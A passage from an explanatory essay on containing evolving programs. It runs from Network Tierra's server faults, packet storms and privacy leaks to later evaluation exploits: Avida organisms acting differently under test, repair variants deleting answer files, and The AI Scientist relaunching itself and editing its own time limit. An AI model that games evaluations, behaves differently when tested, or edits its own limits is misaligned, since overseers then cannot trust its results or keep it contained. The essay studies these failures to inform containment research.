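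Askenazi split the task between two kinds of organism. He first released highly optimised programs that did nothing but copy themselves very fast. These were to displace the wild organisms and then delete themselves, leaving an empty soup. Organisms carrying the useful computation could then move in without competition.

The plan failed because the fast copiers evolved to lose their suicide behavior before the takeover was complete. A copier with a mutation that disabled its suicide would stay in place and keep reproducing while the others died, and its descendants would soon fill the space that Askenazi was trying to clear. Presumably the burdened organisms then faced a tougher competitor than the wild ones, since he had designed it for speed.

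This result is the best evidence for Ray's side of the dispute, but suicide is an extreme case. Hardly any behaviour reduces an organism's offspring more, so selection removes it about as fast as it can remove anything. A computation that reduced offspring by 10 percent, or not at all, would last longer. Ray wrote only that the strategy had not worked "so far", and Askenazi had left out flooding, the one method that everybody expected to succeed.

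He and Simon Fraser demonstrated the experiments in MacTierra, a version of Tierra that Fraser had written from scratch for the Macintosh. Ray (1996) reports in *Simon Fraser's independent MacTierra* that Fraser worked from the published description of Tierra. The demonstration therefore did not test Ray's server, but it confirmed that an outsider could build a system to run Tierran organisms without using any of Ray's code.

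### What TPing revealed about people

Shimomura also warned about privacy. Because Tierra ran on leftover processor time, the speed that TPing reported for a node fell when that machine's user was busy. Someone watching this speed might be able to tell whether the user was at the machine and, over time, learn the user's habits. Some volunteers might find that unacceptable.

The experiment relied on this connection. Ray had written in his proposal that the available processor time would "mirror the activity of the user", and he promised a tool that would let anyone at one participating node observe activity at any other.

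A test in December 1996 confirmed Shimomura's warning. By then, Tierra went to sleep for twenty minutes whenever someone touched the keyboard or mouse. Over 48 hours, one machine in Japan collected 504,589 speed readings from the other nodes in a network of about 140 machines across Japan, the United States and Europe. About 37 percent of the readings were zero, which Ray's group took to mean that Tierra was asleep. By plotting the speeds of individual machines, the group could identify long periods of keyboard and mouse use, and machines that hardly anyone touched.

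A single zero reading was weak evidence, because the software also recorded a zero after three requests had gone unanswered, and messages sometimes got lost. Two days of readings were much more informative. The sleep feature, which Ray's group had added to avoid annoying users, also made those users easier to observe.

Speed was the most revealing value in the TPing record, but several others also described the real machine:

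| Value in the record | What an organism received | What a person could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Tierran instructions executed per second | How busy the machine was, and often whether someone was using it |
| Population and soup size | Number of organisms, and the memory available to them | How much memory the volunteer had set aside |
| Clock time | The machine's clock, which Ray planned to change to local time of day | The user's likely time zone, once he made the change |
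| Time connected | Instructions executed while online, beside the total | Whether the machine was online only part of the time, as with a modem |
| Round-trip time | Milliseconds for a request and its reply | Roughly how far away the machine was on the network |
| Operating system | A number for the general type | What kind of system the machine ran |

These values are hard to reconcile with Ray's claim that organisms could not sense real machines. Anyone who ran a node also received the values and knew what they meant.

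Tierra could have protected users by reporting speeds rarely, or only as daily averages, but this would have hidden the changes that Ray wanted organisms to detect. He could not stop the leak without giving up some of the selection pressure he had wanted a network to provide.

The workshop participants decided to leave the choice to volunteers. What counts as secure depends on what a user will accept, so they wanted Tierra's documentation to explain both the risk of subversion and the TPing leak. The project's FAQ did not include these warnings. In it, Ray assured readers that organisms could not reach their disks and referred them to the workshop report for more on security. Tierra was not yet ready for public release, so he may have meant to add the warnings later.

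### Why nobody worried about escape

The participants unanimously agreed that the common fear of organisms spreading uncontrolled across the internet (the "Terminator 2 / Jurassic Park scenario") was unrealistic, because the virtual machines confined the organisms securely.

Their agreement deserves some weight because Shimomura knew how intruders attacked networks, and Ofria and Brown knew from Avida how digital organisms behaved. The calculation in the previous section also suggests that they were right about organisms multiplying on ordinary computers. But they based their view on Ray's own description of the design, and Shimomura had just said that a design shows only what its builders think a system does.

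Shimomura could not supply the rest because he understood Tierra only in general terms. In *A network experiment*, Ray (1995) described asking institutions around the world for machines, mainly so that Shimomura would have a running network to experiment on. Seven institutions offered about 130 computers, and Ray set up a network with some of them. Shimomura did not want to run his experiments during the workshop, and Ray does not say why. The group instead used the network to practise setting up one of that scale, which nobody had done before.

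The workshop also decided that the documentation need not cover security problems that Tierra shared with other network programs. It aimed to make Tierra as secure as a typical internet program, a much lower standard than the "absolute security" that Ray later claimed. The decision was reasonable for a user's manual, but it left out the weakest point in the argument for containment. An organism might accidentally trigger a fault of the kind found in other network programs, such as a missing check in the server's C code.

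No written review by Shimomura has been found. He may have reported privately to Sun or taken the review no further. He was not among the seventeen people at the second workshop, and the contents page of the *Second Tierra Workshop Report*, which Ray dated June 1996, lists Askenazi's experiments but no section on security. Even a careful review in 1995 would have been too early to cover part of the software, because several of the new instructions were not fully tested until the last week of May 1996.

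## What happened when Network Tierra ran?

Ray finished writing the first network ancestor in May 1996. On 15 May he started it on four nodes with mutation switched off, and it ran for five days. Its senses did not work properly, because the instruction that should have returned information about each node in turn kept returning information about the same one. The mistake turned out to be in the ancestor's code, not the server.

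On 27 May Ray's group began another test on four nodes, this time with mutation switched on. The server soon crashed with segmentation violations, which occur when the operating system stops a program from using memory it isn't allowed to access.

### How mutation found the faults

The ancestor used only some of the 64 instructions and gave them sensible values. Its mutants also executed the others, with whatever numbers were in their registers, and several of the new instructions proved faulty. Mutation quickly exposed faults in the server that five days of normal running had missed. The group spent two weeks patching them.

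Ray did not record which checks had failed, but one of the new instructions shows how one could fail. The instruction copied a 64-byte record about another node from the server's tables into the soup, at an address that the organism supplied. If a mutant supplied an address ten bytes before the end of the soup, and the C function checked only where the record began, the last 54 bytes would overwrite whatever the server stored beyond the soup.

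Ray's argument depended on a reliable interpreter, and in May 1996 he did not have one. Three years later, Ray and Joseph Hart, a programmer who worked with him at ATR, told a conference audience in *Tierra Tutorial* (1999) that no instruction could cause an error that would crash the virtual machine. They described sensible safeguards. An instruction that hits a serious error does nothing, and the processor moves on to the next one. The soup is circular, so an address past the end wraps around to the beginning. The claim may have been true of the software after three years of repairs, but it began as a statement about the design, and the first test with mutation contradicted it.

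### Why a crash was not an escape

When the server crashed, the operating system ended only that program. The organisms in its soup were lost, but nothing suggests that the crashes harmed any files or other software. The effect therefore stayed inside a program that the machine's owner had agreed to run. But something had got past Tierra's own checks, and the real computer's memory protection stopped it. Ray had hardly mentioned this second barrier in his argument.

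This second barrier stops a program from using memory that belongs to something else, but it does not detect when a program damages its own data. A stray write elsewhere in the server's own memory would not have caused a segmentation violation, and the server might have kept running with corrupted records. The crashes are evidence of faults, but the total number of faults can't be determined from them.

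An organism would have needed much more than a stray memory access to take control of the server. The access would have had to be a write, since reading the wrong memory changes nothing. It would have had to change memory that the server owned and that controlled what the server did next, such as the address of the next native instruction. The new bytes would then have had to make the server do something useful to an intruder, whereas a random change would nearly always just crash it. To spread to computers without Tierra, the organism would also have needed to carry working native code for copying itself. Nothing in Ray's account suggests that any organism got past the first of these steps.

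### Why the programs stopped travelling

Testing with mutation resumed in the week of 10 June. Even on a local network, more than 90 percent of the migrating organisms never arrived. An organism that sent ten daughters to other nodes could expect at most one to arrive, while an organism that kept its daughters on its own node lost none in transit. The populations rapidly evolved to reproduce only on their own nodes.

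The server itself caused much of the loss. It checked for incoming messages only between turns of processor time, and handled just one at each check. A turn in the original Tierra lasted about 80 instructions, but a network organism with five processes might run for 3,200 instructions. Messages that arrived in the meantime waited in the operating system's small buffer, and once it was full, any further messages were lost.

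Evolution made the congestion worse. The ancestor checked whether a TPing record was fresh enough by shifting the record's age right several times, which halves a number at each step and drops any remainder. If the result was zero, the organism used the record. Otherwise it requested a new one. An organism that made seven shifts would accept any record less than 128 seconds old. A mutation that disabled three of those shifts would cut the limit to 16 seconds, and the organism would send far more requests. Early in each run, TPing traffic grew by two or three orders of magnitude, then fell as the organisms stopped migrating.

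Ray blamed this growth on mutations that damaged the test, and did not think the extra requests were useful. His group increased the processor time deducted for each request from one unit to ten, and killed any organism that sent a request while it still had an unread reply. He had suggested such a penalty in 1995, but did not add it to the software until the traffic became a problem.

Long-distance travel had failed because the packaged ancestor was too large. It was 2,616 bytes long, and some routes could not carry packets of more than about 1,500 bytes, so it could not get from Japan to the United States. By October 1996, Hart had the server splitting large messages and storing packets as they arrived, which effectively solved the problem of lost migrants.

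The group had also made it more dangerous for organisms to stay on one node. At the second Tierra workshop, Manor Askenazi had suggested killing everything on a node from time to time, so that only immigrants could repopulate it. Ray called this the apocalypse, and in *Network Tierra* he described it as absolute selection against organisms that did not migrate. The first version broke the server's memory handling and queues, because nobody had written them for an organism arriving in an empty soup. After the group fixed these problems, four nodes ran from 21 to 27 June and executed about five billion instructions in total. Ray mentioned no crash in that run.

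### How the programs lost their senses

In November 1996 Ray's group ran the first test in which the whole system seemed to work. It lasted about four days. Organisms captured halfway through still had a separate sensing process, but it no longer compared nodes. It stepped through the server's list and sent each daughter to the next address. An organism captured at the end had no sensing process.

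Part of the reason was that the group had limited each organism to sixteen processes. Copying code usually used a power of two, so while one process was sensing, only eight could copy. An organism that gave up sensing could use all sixteen for copying.

The December test gave much the same result on about 140 machines. The organisms first stopped comparing nodes, then lost the sensing code and picked destinations at random. For the January 1997 run, Ray gave the ancestor eight sensing processes so that it could compare more nodes in its lifetime, but simpler programs that used random numbers outcompeted it too. In a progress report that month, *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, Ray (1997) could say only that selection "might maintain or improve" organisms with different kinds of process.

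Ray (1998), in *Non-functional Sensory System*, analysed a typical survivor from a run with a higher limit. It used 256 processes, all for copying. Its genome had grown to 4,352 bytes, of which it executed only 125, but the processes shared the work so well that they finished a copy in 202 steps, whereas the ancestor took 1,030 steps to copy 320 bytes. The processes then kept running, spaced seventeen bytes apart in the genome. One happened to execute the instruction that released the daughter, and two steps later another sent the mother to an address gathered from a random place in the soup. The server therefore had to handle orders to send messages even when they came from code in almost complete disorder.

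### Packet storms

The international tests continued through January and into February. On 14 February 1997 someone complained that Tierra was causing packet storms, bursts of messages that congested the network. Ray's group withdrew to ATR's internal network to look for the cause.

They found several bugs that Hart named "tar pits". One began when messages reached a node faster than the server could remove them. Once about 76 were waiting, the operating system stopped notifying the server of new ones, and the server never checked for messages again. Organisms that migrated to the node vanished. At the next apocalypse, every organism on the node died, and no immigrants could replace them.

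The apocalypse filled the dead soup with random instructions and left one processor running there so that the node could keep reporting its speed. On average, one in 64 of these instructions sent a TPing request, so a node that executed 10,000 instructions a second could have sent up to about 150 requests a second. The requests still went out because only incoming messages had stopped. They continued for about a day, until the server had received nothing from its neighbours for 24 hours and removed them from its list. Mutants that overused TPing probably supplied many of the messages that pushed nodes into this state.

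The group fixed the bug and deleted the instruction from the language. But another kind of burst remained, in which a surge of emigrating organisms raised the data leaving a node from about 2,000 bytes a second to almost 20,000 for three hours. Ray suspected mutants that did nothing but move, leaving each node before the reaper could reach them. To test this, his group wrote such a program and released 400 copies into four nodes. The copies were gone in less than ten minutes, so he rejected the idea, though he had no better explanation.

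A full-scale test at the end of August suggested that the main problem was ordinary Tierra traffic, not the bursts. Ordinary traffic was enough to overload the lines into sites with slow connections, and it made up half of all data going in and out of some faster sites. Ray called these loads unacceptable and planned to send all traffic between sites through a special server that would measure and limit it. In 1995 he had promised hard limits on communication, but the network had by then run for more than a year without adequate ones.

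The congestion was the kind of escape that Ray's limits were meant to prevent, although bugs in the server contributed to it. It was mild because no organism ran outside a Tierra soup, but it affected people who had not volunteered.

### The senses start to work

At the end of October 1997, Hart found why sensing had never given organisms an advantage. Each organism was supposed to start reading the server's list of nodes at a random place, but a bug in the C code reset every organism to the beginning. *The Network Ancestor* explains that an organism could examine about fifteen nodes while it copied itself, so the whole population had been choosing among the same fifteen or so. On a network of 150 machines they were, as Ray (1998) put it, blind to about 90 percent of the nodes. A program that chose at random used all the nodes, which may be why it kept winning.

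On 3 November the group started a run on sixty machines inside ATR, and for the first time the sensing code survived. Ray wanted organisms with two kinds of process to survive under natural selection, and then wanted evolution to produce more kinds. The run met the first goal. *Functional Sensory System* (Ray, 1998) reported that the senses "remained intact indefinitely", but Ray dated that page less than four months after the repair. The organisms also duplicated some of their genes, and the copies gradually diverged, which biologists regard as an important source of complexity in living things. *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (Ray and Hart, 1999) reported that the organisms had evolved various ways to find processor time.

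The second goal took longer. In 2000, Ray reported in *Evolution of Complexity* that the sensing processes had split into two groups with separate tasks, which raised the number of kinds of process from two to three. He had hoped for this sort of change, but it was far from a Cambrian explosion. He wrote in the same article that digital evolution had "a very limited record of accomplishments".

Once the senses worked, sensing was useful enough to justify the extra code, which partly resolves the earlier doubt. The results also show that a fault in the interpreter can go unnoticed for months. This one harmed nobody, but it distorted the experiment while the group looked for biological explanations.

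### How large was the network, and when did it end?

The largest run with a definite count had 156 machines and ended on 19 May 1997. Ray usually gave the size as about 140 or 150. The machines were at seven institutions: ATR and Aizu University in Japan, the University of Delaware, the Santa Fe Institute, Sussex University, the Free University of Brussels and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne.

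Other accounts give larger figures. *Nerve Garden*, an article about three-dimensional worlds on the internet, describes Ray distributing Tierra to thousands of machines, which he planned but did not achieve. In the newspaper article *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*, Blakeslee reported that the 3 November run was using 150 computers around the world. According to Ray, it used sixty machines at ATR. Blakeslee may have given the number of computers used in the earlier international tests.

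Ray seems never to have opened the network to the public. In the summer of 1996 he expected it to need a year of testing. By 1999 anybody could download Tierra for Linux, Windows, DOS or the Amiga, but in their tutorial that year Ray and Hart were still only proposing the worldwide system of wildlife reserves in cyberspace that Ray had wanted people to join.

Ray did not announce an end to the experiments either. *Welcome to Tom Ray's publications* lists papers on the network's organisms in 1998, 1999 and 2000, and an overview of Tierra at ATR in 2001. A 2003 book included a chapter with the same title as one of the 1998 papers. From 2004 he was publishing on simulated snake-like robots. A short chapter called "Network Tierra" appeared in 2012 in a volume of dialogues from an arts institute. The experiments probably stopped within a year or so of 2000.

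Ray reported no organism that had reached a disk, used memory outside the server or run on a machine without Tierra. This is only moderately reassuring, because although he and his colleagues had good tools for watching the soups, he never described any monitoring of the host computers for damage. They would certainly have heard about a dramatic escape, but they could easily have missed a few corrupted bytes.

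### Why did no organism get out?

The invented language best explains why organisms did not spread to other computers. In 1997 the nodes sent out storms of messages, some of which went astray, but only a Tierra server could run the organisms in them. The language would have protected other computers equally well with a thousand times as many machines, but it did not protect the server itself.

The organisms' small size alone would not have stopped them from doing damage. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, which was 376 bytes long, infected about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. The network ancestor had 320 bytes of heritable code, and some of its descendants had thousands. But the organisms lacked the particular bytes needed to do damage, whereas Slammer's author, like Morris, knew of a specific fault and wrote code to exploit it.

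Organisms also gained nothing by leaving the virtual machine, because only copies in the soups counted toward selection. This is a strong reason why no lineage gradually got better at escaping. But mutants could still cause harm without benefiting from it. Those that crashed the server in May 1996 gained nothing by doing so, and as far as Ray could tell, the same was true of those that flooded the network with requests. Random variation produced these effects faster than selection could remove them.

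The experiment was also small, which matters most for rare faults. In the 156-machine run, Ray's figures for 26 of the machines total 177 billion instructions. If the others kept the same pace, the whole run executed about a trillion. A thousand nodes running 10,000 instructions a second would execute about that many in little more than a day, and Ray had wanted thousands of nodes running for years.

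In November 1997 Ray wrote that his group had watched hundreds of tests. If there were 300 and none produced a serious escape, a standard statistical rule would still allow a true rate as high as 1 percent per test. Even that limit is optimistic, because many of the tests were short, the software kept changing and nobody was checking the hosts. The machines also belonged to institutions that had agreed to take part, so the network was never tested against a hostile volunteer. In the 1998 version of *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, Ray wrote that digital evolution had certainly "not yet operated on adequate scales of time and space". He was explaining why his organisms were still so simple, but the same shortage of time and machines limits what the tests can prove about the server's ability to contain them.

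## How have later evolving programs exploited the systems that ran them?

Network Tierra was too small to show how often evolving programs get past the software that encloses them, but researchers have watched evolution in many other systems. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 cases, chosen from 90 submissions, in which evolution surprised researchers. The accounts are first-hand, because the contributors, including Ray, are co-authors. But the cases were chosen for their interest, so the collection shows what kinds of thing happen, not how often.

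### How Avida encloses its organisms

Several of the stories come from Avida, which Charles Ofria, Titus Brown and Chris Adami created at Caltech in 1993. Tierra inspired it, and according to *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* it became the most widely used platform for research on digital organisms. Its organisms are usually written in an invented language of 28 instructions, which a program written mostly in C++ interprets. Avida therefore protects the real computer the same way Tierra does, and this protection depends just as much on the interpreter.

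Avida separates organisms more strictly than Tierra, where they shared one block of memory and could execute each other's code. In Avida each organism occupies one site on a grid, and *Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* describes a separate simulated processor at every site. The organism's code sits in that processor's own memory. Tierra's 45-instruction parasite could not have reproduced under these rules, because its search for the missing copying code would never have reached a neighbour.

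Avida also supplies organisms with numbers and gives a faster processor to those that return the right result for certain logical operations. The experiments in *Evolution of differentiated expression patterns in digital organisms* rewarded twelve operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The original Tierra had no input or output, so this is an extra opening in the containment, but it is narrow because the organisms' output goes only to Avida, which compares it with the correct answers.

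Organisms still found loopholes in Avida's own rules. The ancestor copied itself in a loop, one instruction at a time, checking after each one whether it had reached the end. A mutation could put a second copy instruction into the loop, so that the check came only after every two instructions copied. In an organism 51 instructions long, the checks come after 50 and 52 copies, so the loop misses the end. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* (2013) explains that Avida's memory is circular, so copying continues from the beginning, and the loop next finds the end after 102 copies. The daughter then has two complete genomes. Nobody had planned this, and the researchers looked into it only after reviewers of a paper pointed out that the data fell into two groups.

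### Playing dead

Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without them also evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he had Avida pause, put the mutant in an isolated test environment and measure its copying speed. If the mutant was faster than its parent, Avida deleted it.

Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main population. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator.

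He changed the test so that its inputs varied in the same way as those in the main environment, but copying speeds kept rising. Some organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow during the test, and if it survived, it could still use the tasks to copy itself faster. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the main population and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

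These organisms affected nothing outside Avida. They used an evaluation exploit, meaning that they got a favourable result through a flaw in the test. This is still relevant to Ray's plan to sell domesticated organisms, because he expected buyers to judge them by their behaviour, as people judge a guard dog. Ofria's organisms behaved well in the test and differently elsewhere. They did not need to intend to deceive, because the test had deleted the mutants that copied quickly in it and spared those that did not.

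### A winning move that used up memory

In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament for programs that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unbounded board. One entry was an evolved neural network that took the state of the board as input and returned the coordinates of its next move. Because its output passed through an exponential function, it could choose squares very far away.

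Some networks evolved to open with an extremely distant move, and they won many games. The opposing programs kept the board in memory and enlarged it to fit each new move. Trying to fit this one made them run out of memory and crash, which counted as a forfeit.

This could easily happen. An exponential function turns an input of 12 into about 160,000. A program storing a square board of that width, at one byte per square, would need about 26 gigabytes. A typical PC of the time had a few dozen megabytes.

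The network had no access to its opponents' memory. It could only return a legal move, and the crash came from how another program handled it. Ray had argued that his organisms' messages were harmless because they were data, but these coordinates were data too. The damage seems to have been limited to the opposing programs, since Lehman and colleagues mention no harm to the computers. Miikkulainen co-wrote the collection, so the account is first-hand, although he gave it about twenty years after the event.

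### A repair program that deleted the answers

GenProg repairs faulty C programs by evolution. It changes the faulty program, runs each variant on a set of tests and breeds from the variants that pass the most. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, GenProg's creators, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), look back on it as an existence proof that software could automatically produce useful patches for real programs.

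GenProg also produced some useless fixes. When researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, their tests checked that the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a variant that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another project, researchers limited the processor time that a variant could use, and variants evolved that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses none.

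In a third case, the tests compared each variant's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files, and gave higher scores for smaller differences. After several generations, many variants suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the files, and with nothing to compare against, the scoring code gave every variant full marks.

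Lehman and colleagues tell this story alongside those about GenProg, but for this one they cite a 2010 paper by Eric Schulte, Stephanie Forrest and Westley Weimer on repairing programs by evolving assembly code, the readable form of native code. All three also co-wrote the collection.

The deletion affected a real disk. It was an escape only if something was supposed to prevent it, and the collection describes no barrier between the variants and the answer files. Repair systems of this kind mostly delete, copy and move code that the faulty program already contains. If that program could already delete files, one misplaced instruction may have been enough to delete the answer files.

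Selection can't have done much to cause the deletion, either, because every variant got full marks afterwards and the one responsible gained no advantage. As with the mutants that crashed Tierra's server, a single random change did the damage before selection could act on it.

### A circuit that picked up radio signals

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a case from electronics. Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but the evolving circuits had only ten transistors and a board of switches that could connect them in many ways. A computer set the switches, measured the physical circuit's output and scored it.

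Layzell's score rewarded a steady frequency close to the target. Hardly any random arrangement of transistors oscillates, so he also had to reward a strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of his 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating reliably. They had apparently amplified radio signals from PCs in the laboratory. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The computer sampled each output for only two milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score. Other circuits depended on nearby equipment. Some stopped working when somebody unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them, and some stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

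The collection includes a similar case, in which Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a programmable chip to tell two tones apart. The circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature. It also performed worse when Thompson disabled parts of the chip that were not connected to the rest.

Bird and Layzell argue that nothing like their radio could evolve in a simulation, because the experimenter decides in advance what can affect a simulated circuit. This supports Ray, since Tierra's organisms could never have evolved to pick up radio signals that Tierra did not simulate. But the argument assumes that the simulation works as designed, and Tierra did not always do so.

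### Why flaws in the test come first

None of these cases was clearly an escape. The organisms that played dead and the repair variants that slept or returned empty lists exploited an evaluation and changed nothing else. The tic-tac-toe player and the variant that deleted files also got their scores through flaws in the evaluation, but they did so by causing real damage, which an enclosure is meant to prevent. Layzell's circuits picked up an outside influence but sent nothing out.

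Most of the collection's stories about loopholes describe harmless evaluation exploits. Robert Feldt, for example, evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a ship, and nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They produced a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no strain on the pilot. This was an ordinary programming fault, and it affected only the score. A similar fault in Tierra could have let an organism write beyond the soup.

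Selection readily finds such flaws because it acts only on the score, and every candidate runs against the code that calculates it. A candidate that exploits a flaw in that code immediately scores higher, whereas damaging the host gives it no advantage unless that also raises its score.

Lehman and colleagues point out that a loophole is also often simpler than a real solution. In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and rewarded them for their average speed over the ground, hoping they would walk. Instead he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Walking requires several limbs to work together, whereas a slightly taller body falls slightly faster, so every small increase in height raised the score.

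Complicated abilities can evolve in Avida when simpler ones earn rewards on the way, but an attack on the host would seldom offer such an easy path. In one experiment, the hardest task was to determine whether two 32-bit numbers were equal, which took between 17 and 43 instructions. About half the populations evolved this ability. In two cases, though, a mutation halved the organism's fitness before a later one completed the ability.

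That weakens the reply made on Ray's behalf, which holds that an attack would have to appear all at once because half of one brings no extra offspring. Evolution can pass through some useless or even harmful steps, but dozens in a row with no benefit until the last are much less plausible.

None of the 32 stories involves a program that spread to another computer. This is some evidence that none of the contributors had seen an escape, because it would have made an excellent story. However, a researcher who saw one might have preferred not to submit it.

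### Evolution without an invented language

In the 1990s Peter Nordin evolved programs directly in native code, mainly for speed, because an interpreter executes many native instructions for each one it simulates. Ray had dropped much the same idea in 1989, partly because native code is brittle. Nordin dealt with the brittleness by limiting how the code could vary. His software changed and exchanged whole instructions, not arbitrary bits, and took them from a short list, mostly arithmetic on the processor's registers. Code at each end of the program, which evolution could not alter, started it and returned control afterwards.

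A mutation could therefore turn an addition into a subtraction, or make it use a different register, but could not turn it into a request to open a file. Ray relied on an interpreter to check instructions as they ran, while Nordin's software never wrote the dangerous ones. This is a reasonable form of containment and does not slow the programs down. It becomes weaker as the list of instructions grows, because loops can create programs that never finish, and instructions that write to memory can write to the wrong place. The repair experiments could not use such a short list because they worked on ordinary programs, which needed a wider range of instructions.

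In *Darwin Inside the Machines*, Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) asked whether malicious software could evolve new behaviour without human help on computers where nobody limits the code. Ször worked for the security company Symantec, and Adami was one of Avida's creators. As far as they knew, malicious software had not yet evolved this way, though there had been some failed attempts.

One reason is that native code is brittle, as Ray had noticed. Iliopoulos and colleagues estimated that a program for Intel-type processors can tolerate a fraction of 1 percent of mutations, compared with anywhere from several percent to tens of percent for programs in artificial-life languages. At 0.5 percent and 30 percent, for example, the chance that a program still works after three random mutations is about 1 in 8 million in native code and 1 in 37 in an artificial-life language. They concluded that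 random changes to native code would hardly ever lead to a new ability, which supports the doubt Ray expressed in 1991.

They did not find this very reassuring, because they thought coarser kinds of change might do less damage. They also pointed out that viruses had already varied by accident. An error in Microsoft Word had randomly corrupted macro viruses, producing thousands of variants. Word's macro interpreter often carried on past the damaged parts, so a variant could survive as long as its copying command was intact.

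Ray had thought programs were unlikely to keep evolving on ordinary, unmodified machines. Here an ordinary word processor introduced the mutations, and its interpreter tolerated enough errors for some of the mutants to keep copying themselves. This corruption mostly produced viruses that did the same thing but looked different to a scanner. Iliopoulos and colleagues called the evolution of complex behaviour "an expected result" under the right conditions, but supported this with a theoretical model and examples, not a working program. They were unsure what defence would work against such software, and acknowledged that most of what evolved might be harmless.

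### Core War with a language model

Like Tierra, Core War, a programming game from 1984, uses an invented language and a simulated machine. Players write short programs called warriors in the language, Redcode, and the last warrior running wins. The simulator puts the warriors in a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and executes one instruction from each in turn. Warriors' code isn't protected from other warriors, so one can write a fatal instruction in an opponent's path, and the opponent's process ends when it executes it.

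In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve warriors. They gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, a short Redcode manual and an existing warrior, and told it to change the warrior in ways that might improve it. The simulator then scored the new warrior in battle. The system kept the best warrior of each behavioural type, because a weak but unusual warrior may lead to a better one. Each round's champion joined the opponents for the next round.

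The score rewarded both survival and killing. In a battle between two warriors, the simulator awarded two points evenly over the battle and split them among the warriors still alive. If one warrior died halfway through, it finished with half a point and the survivor finished with one and a half.

Warriors that the model wrote from scratch beat an average of 1.7 percent of human-designed warriors. The researchers then evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human designs. Together these warriors beat 89 percent of the designs, but a typical one could beat or tie only 28 percent, because it had adapted to a single opponent. This resembles the evaluation exploit in a milder form, since success in training did not reliably carry over to other opponents. Warriors evolved over several rounds against a growing list of past champions did better against human designs they had never met, and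 one beat 80 percent of them.

Kumar and colleagues cite Tierra as a forerunner and make nearly the same case for safety as Ray. Warriors run on an artificial machine in an artificial language, "making it impossible for any generated code to execute outside the sandbox".

The claim is easier to defend for Core War than it was for Network Tierra. Warriors send no messages to other computers, so containing them doesn't depend on a list of addresses or a limit on traffic. The researchers also used a simulator written in Python, which, unlike C, normally stops with an error when a program tries to write past the end of a list. But "impossible" still depends, as Ray's claim did, on the simulator having no serious faults. The simulator also has to limit the resources each warrior uses. The most successful warriors started many processes, because an opponent had to stop them all, and without a limit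 they could have used up the host's memory.

The language model makes a larger difference. Tierra's mutations were random, so Ray could rely on the odds against a working attack. Those odds don't apply to a language model, which has trained on a great deal of text about real computers and their faults. The model couldn't use that knowledge in this experiment because the simulator treated whatever it wrote as Redcode, so a working program in any other language would just have been a bad warrior. Ray had been protected by both an invented language and the low odds of an attack, but this experiment had only the invented language, which contained the warriors and not the model or the software that called the model.

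Kumar and colleagues suggest that the same method could discover real software exploits and defences against them. The evolved programs would then have to act on real software, in languages that real computers run, so the artificial language would no longer contain them.

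## How do researchers contain open-ended AI systems today?

Many researchers in open-ended AI have already given up the artificial language. In their systems, a language model writes each variation in an ordinary programming language, usually Python, and a computer runs and scores the result. Python programs also run on an interpreter, but unlike Tierra's organisms, they can open files, start other programs and contact other computers. They can do anything the user who started them can do, unless something outside them stops them.

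Tierra's mutations were random, whereas a language model uses the existing program and its failures to write a replacement, which may contain a hundred new lines that work together. A run can therefore make progress in a few dozen steps.

### Early warnings and accidents

Jeff Clune, who helped compile the collection of evolutionary surprises, proposed in *AI-GAs* (2019) that algorithms might one day produce advanced AI automatically. He acknowledged that people might not fully understand or control the result. A year later he, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman argued in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-Ended AI* that there is a trade-off between creativity and control. Open-ended systems are useful because they produce things their designers did not foresee, but unforeseen things are hard to guard against. The paper mostly sets out questions for research.

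The first well-known accidents came in 2024 with *The AI Scientist*, a system built by Lu, Lu and colleagues in which a language model thought up machine-learning experiments, wrote and ran the code, and wrote a paper about the results. They reported that the system had very little sandboxing. In one run, its code relaunched itself, and processes multiplied until a person stepped in. In another, it saved so many copies of a model in training that they took up nearly a terabyte of disk. When experiments exceeded their time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

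The runaway processes hardly count as an escape, because the system ran with almost no containment. Lu and colleagues recommended strict sandboxing for anyone who ran it, with a container, a cap on storage, and no internet access except to Semantic Scholar, the database where the system looked up papers. These measures would have handled the processes and the full disk, but even a perfect container will not enforce a time limit that sits in a file the model may edit.

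### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove the change was an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

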